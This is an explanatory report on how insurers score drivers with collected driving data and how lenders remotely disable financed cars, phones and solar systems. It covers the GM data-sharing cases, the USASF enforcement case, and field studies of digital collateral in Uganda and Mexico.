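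### Why losing cover can mean losing the road

Britain and almost every US state require drivers to carry liability insurance. If a driver loses her cover and drives anyway, the authorities can fine her or, in many places, suspend her registration or impound her car. The insurer can't revoke her licence or disable her car, but if no other insurer will cover her, its refusal has much the same effect as a driving ban imposed without a court hearing.

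A driver whose insurer cancels her policy can usually buy cover from another, and US states have schemes of last resort. In Texas, a driver whom two insurers have turned down can apply to an assigned-risk plan, which finds an insurer that must sell her the minimum cover, generally at a higher price. The protection of the open market depends on insurers judging her separately. If they all buy the same score from the same database, an error in it affects every quote she gets.

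### General Motors and the data brokers

The drivers suing General Motors (GM) allege that something close to this happened. Judge Thomas Thrash of the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia sets out their account in *In re Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection* (2026), taking it as true to decide whether the case can go on. From model year 2015, they say, GM's connected-car service, OnStar, collected driving data from every car the company sold. They allege that in 2016 GM added Smart Driver, which logged hard braking, late-night driving and speeds above 80 miles per hour.

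GM sold the data, with names and addresses, to two analytics companies, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions. Each computed driving scores and charged insurers for access. The plaintiffs allege that by 2022 LexisNexis had contracts with five of the ten largest car insurers, and with 42% of the market.

GM had obtained a form of consent, but it penalized dealers who failed to activate OnStar at the point of sale, and the plaintiffs say many dealers clicked through the agreements themselves. The Texas Attorney General, who has sued GM separately, alleges that GM told buyers their car's safety features would be switched off if they refused to enroll. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in January 2025 that some customers did not know they had joined Smart Driver, and that GM recorded some users' locations every three seconds. Insurers used the resulting reports to set rates and deny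 cover. One driver complained to GM, "now you're making me pay more to my insurance company".

Secret scoring undermines the main argument for treating insurers as regulators. A driver who doesn't know that hard braking costs her money has no financial reason to brake more gently, so the score can sort drivers by risk but can't make them safer.

The sale was also a bad deal for the drivers whose data GM sold. GM made about $20 million nationwide, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). The FTC refers to millions of vehicles, so GM earned at most about $10 per vehicle. In Jin and Vasserman's study, the average customer would have paid $93 to avoid being monitored. The programs differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that few drivers would have agreed to the sale at that price.

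GM stopped sharing data with both brokers in March 2024 and ended Smart Driver the next month, according to California Insider's *General Motors to Pay California $12.75 Million Over Consumer Data Violations*. The FTC finalized its order in January 2026. GM may not give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, it must get express consent before collecting data from connected cars, with exceptions such as emergencies, and must let customers obtain their data and ask for its deletion. The order binds GM and OnStar, but not the brokers or the insurers that bought the scores.

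California announced a $12.75 million settlement with GM on May 8, 2026, subject to court approval. The California Attorney General found that drivers there had probably avoided higher premiums because the state bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. In the private lawsuits, Judge Thrash ruled on April 22, 2026, that GM and the two brokers must face most of the claims, including credit-reporting claims against the brokers, as Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers' Data* (2026) reported.

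### Allstate, Arity and the phone

Texas alleges that Allstate and its subsidiary Arity gathered location data on more than 45 million people through apps rather than cars, paying app developers millions of dollars to include Arity's tracking code. The state sued both companies on January 13, 2025. WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) identifies the suit as the first by a state attorney general under such a law. Texas also alleges that insurers used the data to raise premiums and refuse cover, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025).

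Plaintiffs in a parallel class action in Illinois say that Arity's software recorded passengers on buses, in taxis and on a roller coaster as drivers. Allianz's German customers had complained of similar mistakes, but they had joined a program and could see their trips. People who don't know that an app is scoring them can't correct its mistakes. Judge Jeremy Daniel ruled on March 3, 2026, that selling such data to insurers as driving records, without warning of such mistakes, could be materially misleading under credit-reporting law. He let that claim proceed, along with the wiretapping claims and most of the privacy claims, but dismissed the computer-hacking claims, the National Law Review reports.

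Texas has had more trouble with its suit. In April 2025 a state judge dismissed Allstate Corp. and Arity 875, the company behind the software, because neither had enough presence in Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). An appeals court heard the jurisdiction question on May 21, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026) reports that the justices seemed divided, with the chief justice leaning toward letting Texas sue. Neither the Texas dismissal nor the Illinois ruling decided whether the companies did what their accusers say.

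### Paying the software to drive

A newer kind of policy rewards drivers for letting software do some of the driving. In January 2026 the US insurer Lemonade announced cover for Tesla owners, starting in Arizona, that cuts the price per mile by about half while the car's Full Self-Driving software is steering. On the earlier tariff of $30 a month plus 6 cents a mile, a driver who uses the software for 800 of her 1,000 monthly miles, at 3 cents each, would pay $30 + $12 + $24 = $66 instead of $90.

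The discount rewards drivers for letting the car drive itself and for choosing a particular company's car. At launch, Tesla still required drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over, but a price that depends only on whether the person or the car is steering is the same for attentive and distracted drivers.

A lower price per mile with the software on doesn't prove that it drives better than the owner. Suppose a highway mile costs an insurer 3 cents in claims and a city mile 6 cents, whoever is driving. If owners use the software mostly on highways and drive themselves in the city, its miles will cost about half as much as theirs even if it is no safer. The discount gives drivers the same incentive to use the software whether or not it is safer. Three cents a mile is too little to make a driver leave it on in heavy rain for one trip, but it adds up to $360 a year over 12,000 miles.

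## How does a lender switch off a car or a phone, and what goes wrong?

Lenders disable cars with a starter interrupt device, which needs only a switch on the wire to the starter motor, a way to send that switch a command, and a record of who has paid.

Most of these devices are in cars bought with subprime loans, which are high-interest loans to people with poor credit records. Many of these borrowers use "buy here, pay here" dealers, which both sell the car and lend the money for it. The best-known figure for the number of devices dates from September 2014, when Michael Corkery and Jessica Silver-Greenberg reported in the New York Times that lenders had fitted them to about two million US vehicles. *The Vehicle Monitoring and Collection Technology Era* (Elvy, 2024) cites a 2016 estimate by a device maker's vice president that up to 70% of subprime borrowers' cars had technology for monitoring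 the car or collecting the debt. That estimate includes GPS trackers that can't disable a car. Neither number is an official count, and a company that sells the devices has a reason to overstate how common they are.

### From a late payment to a car that won't start

The servicer, the company that collects payments on a loan, keeps a ledger of every amount owed and every amount received. Its software uses the ledger to calculate the days past due, meaning the number of days since a missed payment was due.

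A rule then determines what action to take based on that number. USASF Servicing, a Georgia company whose lockouts led to a federal court case, sounded warning tones in the car for the first four days after a missed payment and disabled the car on the fifth. It made an exception for borrowers who had promised to pay. Without such a promise, a borrower who missed a payment due on the 1st would hear the tones from the 2nd to the 5th, and her car wouldn't start on the 6th.

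To disable the car, the servicer sends a command over the mobile phone network, usually through the device supplier's computers, to a small box behind the dashboard. The box contains a relay, an electrically operated switch. When the relay opens, no current reaches the starter motor, so the car won't start. A running engine doesn't need the starter, so a properly fitted device can't stop a moving car.

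Turning the car back on means going through every step again. The payment has to reach the ledger, the rule has to clear the account, the servicer has to send a second command, and the device in the car has to receive it. Suppose a borrower sends $400 by bank transfer on the 4th, the car is locked on the 6th, and the payment reaches the ledger on the 8th. Her car is off for two days even though she paid before it was locked. If she parked in an underground garage with no signal, the car may stay off even after the servicer has released it.

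### Keypads, warning tones and boundaries

Older devices didn't need a network. The borrower received a code with each payment and typed it into the car so that it would start until the next payment was due. If she didn't enter a new code in time, the car locked automatically. A networked device usually lets the car run until it receives a command to lock it.

With a keypad, a borrower who has paid can lose the use of her car because the code never reached her or she copied it wrongly. With a networked device, a lock command that never arrives does her no harm, but she can be locked out if one is sent by mistake or if the command to unlock never arrives.

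Some lenders use other hardware, and Elvy mentions valves that stop fuel from reaching the engine and switches that disconnect the battery. A fuel valve is more dangerous than a relay on the starter wire because it can stop a running engine. In 2013, T. Candice Smith of Las Vegas told Nevada legislators that her steering wheel had locked up and her car had shut off while she was driving on Interstate 15. She barely reached the shoulder, according to a 2018 Pew Charitable Trusts article on kill switches. A starter relay working as designed can't shut off a moving car, but a fuel valve, bad wiring or an unrelated fault could. Her testimony doesn't show which was the cause.

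The same device also sounds warning tones. USASF's device beeped for ten seconds every time the driver turned the car on or off. Passengers hear the beeps too, which can reveal the debt to a colleague or a date.

A geofence is a boundary on a map. The box locates the car by GPS, and the lender gets an alert if the car leaves the permitted area. Lenders use these boundaries to find cars that borrowers may be trying to hide. Elvy describes a woman who fled to a shelter to escape an abusive husband. Her loan agreement restricted her driving to four counties, and moving to the shelter allegedly broke that term. The lender used the tracker to find the car and had it towed. She then feared that her husband could find out from the towing company where she was.

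In her case the technology worked as the lender intended. She had driven across a county line, outside the boundary set in the contract, and GPS could not detect that she was escaping violence.

### Phones, solar systems and connected cars

A lender that finances a phone doesn't need to add any hardware. The seller registers the phone's serial number with a locking service, such as Samsung's Knox Guard, and the phone installs the locking software when the customer sets it up. The software has deeper access than an ordinary app, so the customer can't delete it, even by wiping the phone. After a missed payment, the lender sends a command over the internet and the phone displays a payment notice in place of its normal screen, usually allowing only emergency calls.

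A customer could evade the command by keeping the phone offline, so some services let the lender set the phone to lock itself if it hasn't connected for a certain number of days. This can also lock out people who have paid, such as someone who spends several weeks working in a place with no signal.

Locking a phone can also make it harder to repay the loan. While a driver with a disabled car can still pay from her phone, a customer with a locked phone may lose access to her banking app and the number she uses to receive wages. Unless the lender lets her pay from the locked screen, she has to borrow another phone or find an agent who takes cash.

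Home solar systems use pay-as-you-go financing, which is credit for a product that works only while small, frequent payments continue. The customer gets a panel, a battery, some lights and a control box. She pays through her phone, receives a numeric code by text message and types it into the box. If the price is 50 cents a day, $3.50 buys a week. In other systems, such as those M-KOPA introduced in Kenya, the box has its own SIM card and receives the credit directly. When the paid days run out, the box stops sending power from the battery to the lights and sockets.

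A solar customer can lose power without being in arrears, because the box counts only the days she has bought. An undelivered text message or a payment sent to the wrong account number cuts off her power just as a missed payment would.

Newer cars, like financed phones, can be controlled remotely through their own software, so the customer has no box to find or remove. Elvy describes carmakers that charge a monthly fee for heated seats, faster acceleration or driver assistance and can turn those functions off if the customer stops paying. Losing a heated seat is far less serious than losing the car, but both depend on the manufacturer's ability to change the car remotely.

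In July 2026, a story about a remotely disabled Ford Bronco spread widely online. Ford denied it, and it remains unverified. The story may have seemed plausible because cars can be disabled remotely and Ford had applied for a patent on cars that could help repossess themselves.

### Correct lockouts that still cause harm

Erin Hayes, a driver near Raleigh, North Carolina, forgot a car payment in 2013. When she tried to drive home from work, her Kia beeped and wouldn't start. She was 20 minutes from home and didn't know that the lender had installed a device that could disable the car. Pew Charitable Trusts reported that the lender turned the car back on for an hour and told her it would cut it off again if she hadn't paid by then. The same thing happened with her next car.

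The New York Times reported in 2014 that Mary Bolender of Las Vegas needed to take her daughter, who had a high fever and an asthma flare-up, to an emergency room, but her van wouldn't start. She was three days behind on a payment, and the lender had locked the van. She could drive it only if someone at the lender agreed. The lockout followed the lender's rule, but it harmed Bolender far more than a three-day delay harmed the lender.

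Lockouts can also hit the same people repeatedly when their payments fall due just before payday. Sophia Romero, a legal aid lawyer in southern Nevada, told Pew Charitable Trusts that many of her clients were in this position and that "their cars were off most of the time". For example, someone who is paid on the 10th and owes $400 on the 1st would be nine days late every month. Under USASF's schedule, her car would be off from the 6th until the payment posted, at least four days a month, although she pays in full every time. Moving the due date to the 11th would end the problem, and the lender would wait at most ten extra days, once.

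Lenders and device makers reply that the alternative is often repossession. Michael Guerrero, a lawyer who advises lenders, told Pew Charitable Trusts that the devices cut repossession costs, let borrowers restart the car as soon as they pay, and help some people get credit. Restarting a car is certainly quicker than recovering it from an impound lot. This defence doesn't apply to borrowers who have paid, and the next section looks at whether lockouts leave those in default better off.

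### Where errors enter

The first possible source of error is the ledger. Suppose a servicer mistakenly charges a borrower twice for insurance at $100 a month. She pays the $400 she owes for the car and $100 for the insurance, but the ledger shows $600 due, so the account is $100 short. If the software treats any shortfall as a missed payment, it will lock her car even though she has paid what she owes under the contract.

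Agreements to delay a shutoff are another weak point because they usually start as phone calls. An employee who agrees to wait until Friday must then enter the agreement in a system that the lockout software checks. If the employee forgets, or the two systems don't exchange data, the software disables the car before Friday.

A third problem is that the device can stay in the car after the loan ends. In 2022, a driver in Georgia was stranded at night in an unfamiliar place when his car wouldn't start. He said he had paid off the loan two years earlier, according to a local television report that Elvy cites. The cause was a starter interrupt device that was still in the car. It may have malfunctioned, or someone may have activated it. In Szabo's design, the final payment permanently ends the lender's access to the car. In practice, someone has to remove the device or disable it permanently,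 and Elvy asks who should be responsible for that. The lender is the better candidate, because it chose to install the device and knows when the loan ends.

A device can also break. The relay sits in the circuit that starts the car, so a failed relay or a loose wire can keep the car from starting, just as a lender's command would. To the driver, the fault looks like a lockout, a flat battery or a broken starter motor, so she may pay for a tow and a mechanic before she learns whom to call.

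Anyone with a login can also cause a lockout. In 2010, police in Austin, Texas, arrested a 20-year-old man who had been laid off by a car dealer, Texas Auto Center. Wired reported that he had allegedly used another employee's account to enter the dealer's lockout system, disabling cars and making their horns sound. More than 100 customers had problems that were unrelated to their payments. An outsider with a stolen password could have done the same, and a break-in at a device supplier could affect many lenders' customers at once.

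Lenders' staff can also misuse the monitoring that comes with a lock. In 2012, the FTC announced settlements with DesignerWare, a software company, and seven companies that rented out computers. DesignerWare's program let the rental companies disable a computer if the customer fell behind on payments. It could also record what people typed and take webcam photographs, including inside their homes. This gave the rental companies much more information than they needed for the legitimate purpose of recovering stolen computers.

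### The USASF case

These reports describe individual cases, and most rely on the borrower's account. The best evidence of how often a lender makes mistakes comes from *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US federal consumer finance law, sued the company on August 2, 2023. USASF collected loans for an affiliate, U.S. Auto Sales, which had 31 buy-here-pay-here dealerships in the Southeast. According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2023), nearly all the cars whose loans USASF serviced from March 2016 had starter interrupt devices.

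The CFPB alleged that USASF had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times and wrongly sounded warning tones more than 71,000 times. It attributed the errors to faulty programming, systems that failed to communicate and staff mistakes. At least 5,200 of the wrongful shutoffs happened when the borrower wasn't in default or had promised to pay, and another 1,500 happened after USASF had explicitly promised not to disable the car.

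The 1,500 broken promises must be part of the 7,500 disables, because the damages the court later awarded imply about 7,520 disables at $500 each. The CFPB's press release gives the two figures in separate sentences, so they could be mistaken for a total of 9,000. Together with the 5,200, the 1,500 make 6,700, which leaves about 800 disables unexplained in the complaint. A later CFPB summary, *USASF Servicing, LLC*, refers to nearly 80,000 wrongful activations. That figure combines the disables and the tones, about 78,500 in total, and is not the number of cars that failed to start.

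The 7,500 count covers only breaches of USASF's own policy, so it doesn't measure whether that policy was reasonable. If a borrower was five days late and USASF disabled her car while she was on her way to a hospital appointment, her case isn't included.

According to the complaint, USASF was also slow to correct billing errors. It billed borrowers twice for insurance at least 34,000 times, at a cost of about $1.9 million. (The press release gives the figure as 34,000 consumers, but one person could have received several wrong bills.) From 2019 to 2021, USASF took more than 120 days on average to fix these errors, and more than a year in over 5,800 cases. It repossessed cars from some borrowers who fell behind only because of the double billing. Because USASF disabled cars after five days, it was likely to act on a billing error months before finding it.

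Repossession went wrong too, but in far fewer cases. USASF ordered a repossession after 60 days, or if the borrower missed part of a delayed down payment. It admitted 78 wrongful repossessions, and the CFPB alleged that it also wrongfully repossessed four cars belonging to service members on active duty. In at least 47 cases, the borrower had made a payment that should have stopped the repossession, but USASF hadn't closed the order. Until December 2021, it had no automatic way to tell its repossession contractor that a borrower had paid.

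That makes about 90 wrongful disables for every wrongful repossession. The comparison can't show which process was more accurate, because the total number of disables and repossessions isn't public. It does show that easier enforcement leads to more mistakes overall. A repossession requires a contractor, a truck and a two-month wait, so a company orders fewer of them and has more time to notice a payment.

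### A default judgment

USASF never answered the complaint. On August 25, 2023, three weeks after the CFPB sued, it filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells what a company owns to pay its creditors. Its affiliate U.S. Auto Sales listed assets and liabilities of up to $100 million each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Subprime-Focused Car Dealer U.S. Auto Sales Goes Bankrupt* (2023).

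The trustee, Beskrone (2023), did not dispute the facts in *Response of Don A. Beskrone, Chapter 7 Trustee of USASF Servicing, LLC*, but he objected to a default, the formal finding that a defendant has failed to defend the case. He argued that there was no urgency because the company had stopped operating, and that the CFPB's claim for money should go through the bankruptcy process with everyone else's. Judge Victoria Marie Calvert of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia disagreed. In her *Opinion and Order* (2024), issued on August 28, she ruled that bankruptcy doesn't halt a government agency's suit to protect the public, and found USASF liable for unfair practices.

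In a default, the court treats the plaintiff's properly alleged facts as admitted, so the CFPB's numbers were never tested at trial. They are still stronger than an ordinary unanswered accusation, because the CFPB alleged that USASF had admitted the 7,500 disables, 71,000 tones and 78 repossessions to the agency.

Judge Calvert was more cautious about the money. The CFPB wanted flat amounts for each kind of harm, but its data scientist had used figures that the agency's lawyers gave her. Calvert asked for better evidence, and the agency submitted a declaration from Christopher Kulka, one of its auto finance specialists, who had studied the market for 15 years. He relied on research, industry data and statements from affected borrowers, and called the amounts conservative. Calvert accepted them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order* (2024), issued on November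 26.

| Harm | Amount | Damages awarded | What the total implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful disable | $500 each | $3,760,266 | About 7,520 disables |
| Wrongful warning tones | $100 a day | $21,250,300 | 212,503 days of tones |
| Wrongful repossession | $5,000 each | $508,800 | $410,000 for 82 repossessions, plus $98,800 that the judge did not itemize |

The tones account for 83% of these damages. The roughly 71,000 wrongful warnings lasted a total of 212,503 days, which averages three days, or $300, each. That is more than half the $500 awarded for a car that won't start. It is probably too high by comparison, because a borrower who hears the beeps loses time on the phone and may feel embarrassed, but she can still get to work. The $500 is also the same whether the car was off for an hour or a week. USASF had no lawyer in court to challenge Kulka, so the figures are a rough guide to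 the cost of a wrongful lockout.

The judgment totaled $42.6 million. Besides the $25.5 million above, it included $5.8 million in refunds for insurance-like products that borrowers could no longer use, $1.3 million in interest and a $10 million penalty.

### Have the borrowers received anything?

USASF was bankrupt and unlikely to pay in full, but the CFPB has a pool of penalties that other companies have paid. On May 30, 2025, it set aside $32,627,689 from this pool for USASF's borrowers, according to the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* page. That is the whole judgment apart from the penalty. The money must also cover people whom USASF billed twice or whose payments it misapplied. The judge set no separate amount for them, so a borrower whose car wouldn't start may not get exactly $500.

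The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026), published in March, said that payments in the USASF case should begin in fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. The CFPB's undated list, *Payments to harmed consumers by case*, doesn't include USASF among its ongoing or closed cases. It does include Performant Recovery and Western Benefits, where payments were due to start in the same year. The CFPB explains that payments may not have begun in cases missing from the list.

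There is therefore no public sign that any of these borrowers has received money. The earliest wrongful lockouts date from 2016, so some people may have waited ten years for compensation.

### What a small error rate does to 100,000 loans

Suppose a servicer has 100,000 loans and wrongly locks 0.1% of the cars each month. That is 100 wrongful lockouts a month, or 1,200 a year. If the errors fall at random, a borrower has about a 95.3% chance (0.999⁴⁸) of avoiding one over a four-year loan. Roughly 4,700 borrowers would be wrongly locked out at least once.

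An error rate of 0.1% a month is plausible. Over four years, it would produce 4.8 wrongful disables for every 100 borrowers. USASF's affiliate sold one add-on product to around 64,000 customers between 2017 and 2021, so USASF had at least that many borrowers. Its 7,500 wrongful disables therefore amount to fewer than 12 for every 100 borrowers, and the exact figure depends on how many other borrowers it had.

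The servicer might not notice these errors. Suppose it locks 8,100 cars a month, 8,000 of them because the borrower reached the fifth day without paying and 100 by mistake. Then 1.2% of the lockouts are wrong. If a manager checks 50 lockouts at random, there is a 54% chance that she finds no errors. She could then reasonably conclude that the system works, even though it wrongly locks 100 people's cars each month.

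At the court's figure of $500 each, the 100 wrongful lockouts a month do $50,000 of harm. If an employee spent five minutes checking the ledger and the call notes before each of the 8,100 lockouts, the work would take 675 hours and cost $16,875 at $25 an hour, or about 17 cents per loan. If the check caught 90 of the 100 errors, it would prevent $45,000 of harm. The check is clearly worth making, but the servicer would pay for it and the borrowers would get the benefit. The servicer therefore saves money by skipping the check unless wrongful lockouts cost it something.

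## Do lockouts make borrowers repay, and are borrowers better off?

The main defence of lockouts, despite mistakes like USASF's, is that lenders who can switch a product off will lend to people they would otherwise turn away. Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021), in *Digital Collateral*, tested this in Uganda by offering the same loan with and without a lock. They worked with Fenix International, then the country's largest provider of home solar systems.

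### The school-fee trial

Fenix sold solar systems on pay-as-you-go terms and then offered its better payers cash loans at the start of each school term, when fees are due. The paid-off system became digital collateral for the new loan, so Fenix could lock it again if the family fell behind.

The trial loan was for 300,000 Ugandan shillings ($81), about 6% of an average household's annual income. A family paid a deposit of 50,000 shillings and got seven free days of light. It then owed 3,000 shillings (81 cents) a day for 100 days, and the battery supplied no power on days the family hadn't paid for. A family that paid every day faced an annual interest rate of 119%. Paying every other day lowered the rate to 64%, because the total owed stayed the same, but left the family without power from the battery every other night.

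In May 2019, the researchers texted 27,081 customers who had paid off their systems, and 3,300 replied that they were interested. The researchers randomly divided these 3,300 customers into four groups. The control group got no offer. The secured group was offered the loan described above, and the unsecured group was offered the same loan without the lock. The "surprise unsecured" group got the secured offer, but after a family accepted, staff told them the lock wouldn't apply.

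| | Unsecured | Surprise unsecured | Secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms when deciding | No lock | Lock | Lock |
| Terms when repaying | No lock | No lock | Lock |
| Accepted the loan | 51% | 46% | 44% |
| Average share repaid after 150 days | 57% | About 61% | 70% |

After 200 days, average repayment had reached 62% without the lock and 73% with it. The share of families who had repaid in full was 47% without the lock and 66% with it.

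### What the surprise was for

If Gertler and colleagues had compared only the secured and unsecured groups, they could not have known whether the lock reduced adverse selection, by deterring people who expected to default, or moral hazard, by making the same people repay more reliably.

Families in the secured and surprise groups had all accepted a loan that they believed came with a lock, so they should be similar people. Only the secured families could lose their power, so the 9-point gap in repayment between the two groups at 150 days is the effect of the lock on behavior. Families in the surprise and unsecured groups repaid under identical terms, but those in the surprise group had been willing to risk a lockout, so the gap of about 4 points between them is the effect of selection.

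About two-thirds of the gain came from moral hazard and one-third from adverse selection. The split is less certain than the total, because the selection effect alone was not statistically significant. Some families in the surprise group also learned, before paying the deposit, that there would be no lock. Among families who paid the deposit before staff visited, the total effect was 1.5 to 2 times as large, and moral hazard still explained most of it.

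The lock is unlikely to have worked simply as a reminder, because Fenix texted every borrower before, on and after the due date.

Almost all of the gain came from changed behavior among customers with a poor record on their first solar loan, while most of it came from selection among better payers. Families who put the highest value on a day of electricity were significantly less likely to accept a loan with a lock than one without, while other families accepted both equally often. The lock therefore kept out some people who valued electricity highly as well as some who would not have paid.

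All these customers had already repaid one loan, so the trial probably understates how much a lock would do to screen new borrowers.

### What the lender earned

The published version of *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024) reports that the lock raised the lender's annual rate of return by 49 percentage points. The July 2023 working paper put the increase at 38 points, which was 3.2 points a month multiplied by 12. If annualized the same way, the published figure is about 4.1 points a month.

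The estimate is sensitive to errors in running the trial. Fenix started 16% of the loans on the wrong terms, for example by leaving the lock on for a family in an unsecured group, and usually corrected them within weeks. When the researchers dropped these loans from the 2023 calculation, the increase rose to 4.5 points a month, or 54 points a year. The published figure lies between the two 2023 results, and the researchers don't explain the revision in the abstract.

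In the 2023 version, the secured loans still lost 3.7% a month, compared with 6.9% for the unsecured loans. Fenix's own school-fee loans from the year before, also secured by a lock, had made 5.1% a month. For the trial, Fenix lent larger sums than usual and accepted customers it would normally have refused, and the losses came from the worst-paying third of them. The lock reduced losses, but Fenix still had to choose its borrowers carefully.

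### What families gained and what they gave up

Offering families a loan raised school enrolment from 88% to 91%. About half of the families took the loan, so enrolment rose by around six percentage points among those who did, halving the share of their children who were out of school. Children also missed fewer days, and spending on school rose by 26% per child.

The researchers found no sign of financial distress afterward. Families offered loans did not sell more of their belongings than the control group, and they were no more likely to run short of money for food or medical treatment. They borrowed about $23 more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

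These benefits came from the credit, since the gains did not differ significantly across the three loan groups. The lock helped families only if Fenix would not have lent without it, which is probably true given how much money Fenix lost on the unsecured loans. But the researchers measured the gains on loans that lost money even with the lock, and a lender would not keep making those. In ordinary years Fenix lent to better payers, whose children may have been more likely to be in school even without a loan.

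The main drawback for borrowers was going without light. The median secured family's system was off on 50 of the first 200 days. If a night of light is worth 1,000 shillings to the family, it lost 50,000 shillings' worth, as much as the deposit on the loan. On some of those nights the family didn't much need the power, and being able to skip them is part of the appeal of pay-as-you-go. On others it had no money.

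A family in the second position can lose more than the light. Sun-Connect's *Remote Lockouts*, by Daniel Waldron, a consultant for the financial-inclusion group CGAP, and Anne Marie van Swinderen, a researcher on household finance, describes Harima, a customer in eastern Uganda. When her lights went off, her neighbors could see that she had no money, and she was ashamed. In a 2017 survey of 1,327 Ugandans, some respondents said that a lockout would force them to buy kerosene, making it harder to catch up on payments. After interviewers explained the basics of pay-as-you-go, 63% were more interested in buying solar that way. After they explained the lock, interest fell to 40%.

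Gertler and colleagues argue that families who took the loan when they could have refused it must have expected to be better off with it. They acknowledge that people who give too much weight to the present may borrow too much at high interest rates, which weakens this argument. Someone who knows she has this tendency may welcome a lock as a way of making herself pay.

### How strong should the lock be?

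The threat of losing ordinary collateral makes borrowers pay, and if they don't, the lender can sell it. Locking a solar home system only provides the threat. When a family can't pay, a lockout cuts off the system's power without benefiting the lender.

Gertler and colleagues model a lock's strength as the fraction of the product's value that the borrower loses, from 0 for no lock to 1 for a complete one. In their model, a borrower with money pays if that loss is at least as large as the payment. A stronger lock makes more people pay, so the lender can serve more customers. But it also takes more from borrowers who have no money and lets the lender charge higher prices.

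Suppose 100 households each value a solar kit at $125. Each kit costs the lender $70, and each household gets one now in return for paying $100 later. When the payment is due, 20 households have no money.

| Value lost when locked | Loss to a borrower who doesn't pay | Who pays | Total gain, after the cost of the kits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | Nobody, so the lender doesn't lend | $0 |
| 50% | $62.50 | Nobody, so the lender doesn't lend | $0 |
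| 80% | $100 | The 80 who have money | 80 × $125 + 20 × $25 − $7,000 = $3,500 |
| 100% | $125 | The 80 who have money | 80 × $125 − $7,000 = $3,000 |

The 80% lock is the best of these. It is just strong enough to get everyone who can pay to do so, and it leaves each of the other 20 households with $25 worth of use, perhaps one lamp or a phone charger. With a complete lock, the lender could also raise the price to $125. The same 80 households would still pay, but the whole $3,000 would go to the lender.

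The example assumes that every household values the kit equally. In reality values differ, so weakening the lock makes some people stop paying, and the result depends on how many. The result in the later study from Mexico differs from the one in the example.

### Phones on credit in Mexico

*Digital Collateral* covered a cash loan to existing customers. Gertler and Green then studied people buying a phone, together with the economists Renping Li and David Sraer. *The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing* (2025) uses a lender's experiment in Mexico with 28,786 applicants, which ran from November 2018 to June 2019. In the October 2025 version, they estimate that access to the loans was worth as much to the average applicant as a 3.4% rise in income for two years.

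The lender randomly varied the price of the loan and the minimum down payment, giving eight combinations. Customers could spread payments over 3, 6, 9 or 12 months. The price was a multiple of the amount borrowed. On a 6-month loan with a multiple of 1.54, someone who borrowed $100 repaid $154, which is an annual interest rate of 182%. If she missed a weekly payment, the phone locked until she made the next payment, but the total she owed didn't grow.

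About 52% of applicants took a loan. The average phone cost $206, and buyers paid 31% of the price up front. Only 32% had repaid in full by the end of the contract, although 74% had within two years. Where the lender charged a higher multiple, fewer people borrowed, and those who did repaid less.

Every phone in the experiment had a lock, so the experiment can't directly show the lock's effect. The researchers instead built a model of a customer whose income varies from week to week and who decides each week whether using the phone is worth the payment. They fitted the model to behavior in four of the eight groups, then checked its predictions against the other four. The model predicted how many people would borrow quite accurately, but it predicted repayment less accurately where long loans were especially expensive.

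The estimated gain from the loans is 3.4%, compared with a world in which customers could only buy a phone with cash. At the model's average income of around $35 a week, that is about $1.19 a week, or $124 over two years. People who took a loan gained 6.2%.

### Who gains and who loses?

The lender sorted applicants into four risk groups, and the gains were much larger for the safest ones. The table shows the average gain for everyone in each group, including people who didn't borrow, as a percentage of income.

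| Risk group | At the lender's usual prices | If competition cut the lender's return to 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Safest | 4.8% | About 8.4% |
| Second | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Third | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Riskiest | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Everyone | 3.4% | 6.0% |

The lender's estimated annual return was between 143% and 201%, so it had plenty of room to lower prices. The researchers report an overall gain under competition of 6.0% in their introduction and 7.2% in their conclusion. Weighting the four groups by size gives about 6%, so only the lower figure fits their other results.

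People with middle incomes gained most. Richer applicants could often pay cash, and the poorest found the loans too expensive to take. About 22% of borrowers missed at least half of their payments during the contract, and nearly 40% of those with 12-month loans did. Someone who paid the deposit and several instalments before losing her income may well have ended up worse off than if she had never borrowed.

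The 3.4% doesn't include that regret, because it measures what customers could expect when they signed. In the model, nobody takes a loan that she expects to leave her worse off. The economist Sasha Indarte made this point about an earlier draft in discussion slides that share the paper's title, *The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing*. She noted that people who never use these loans could still lose. If the safest borrowers switch to phone loans with locks, other lenders are left with riskier customers and may raise their prices.

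Indarte also doubted that customers valued their phones as highly as the model implied. Some may have kept paying because they were ashamed to default. The model would attribute their payments to the value they placed on their phones, and so overstate what the loan was worth to them.

The Ugandan trial partly supports her doubt. In the Mexican model, the safest customers repay 82% of what they owe by the end of the contract with a complete lock and nothing without one. Yet Ugandan families whose lights the lender could not shut off repaid 62%. These families aren't a perfect comparison, because they had already repaid one loan and hoped for more. But people do repay for reasons other than a lock, and the Mexican estimates leave those reasons out.

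The researchers also tried changing the rules. Weaker locks, which would leave part of the phone working, made customers in every risk group worse off because more people stopped paying and the lender had to charge more. This is the opposite of the solar kit example. Allowing customers to miss a certain number of payments before a lock took effect did better, raising the gains by 5% to 14%. Customers can save these missed payments for bad weeks, whereas a weak lock reduces the penalty for skipping every payment, including in good weeks. Too large an allowance was harmful, as were late fees and locks that lasted for several weeks after a missed payment.

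These results come from a model, and no lender in the study offered such an allowance. Still, they suggest that lenders should consider when the lock begins before they consider how much of the phone it disables.

### Does this carry over to cars?

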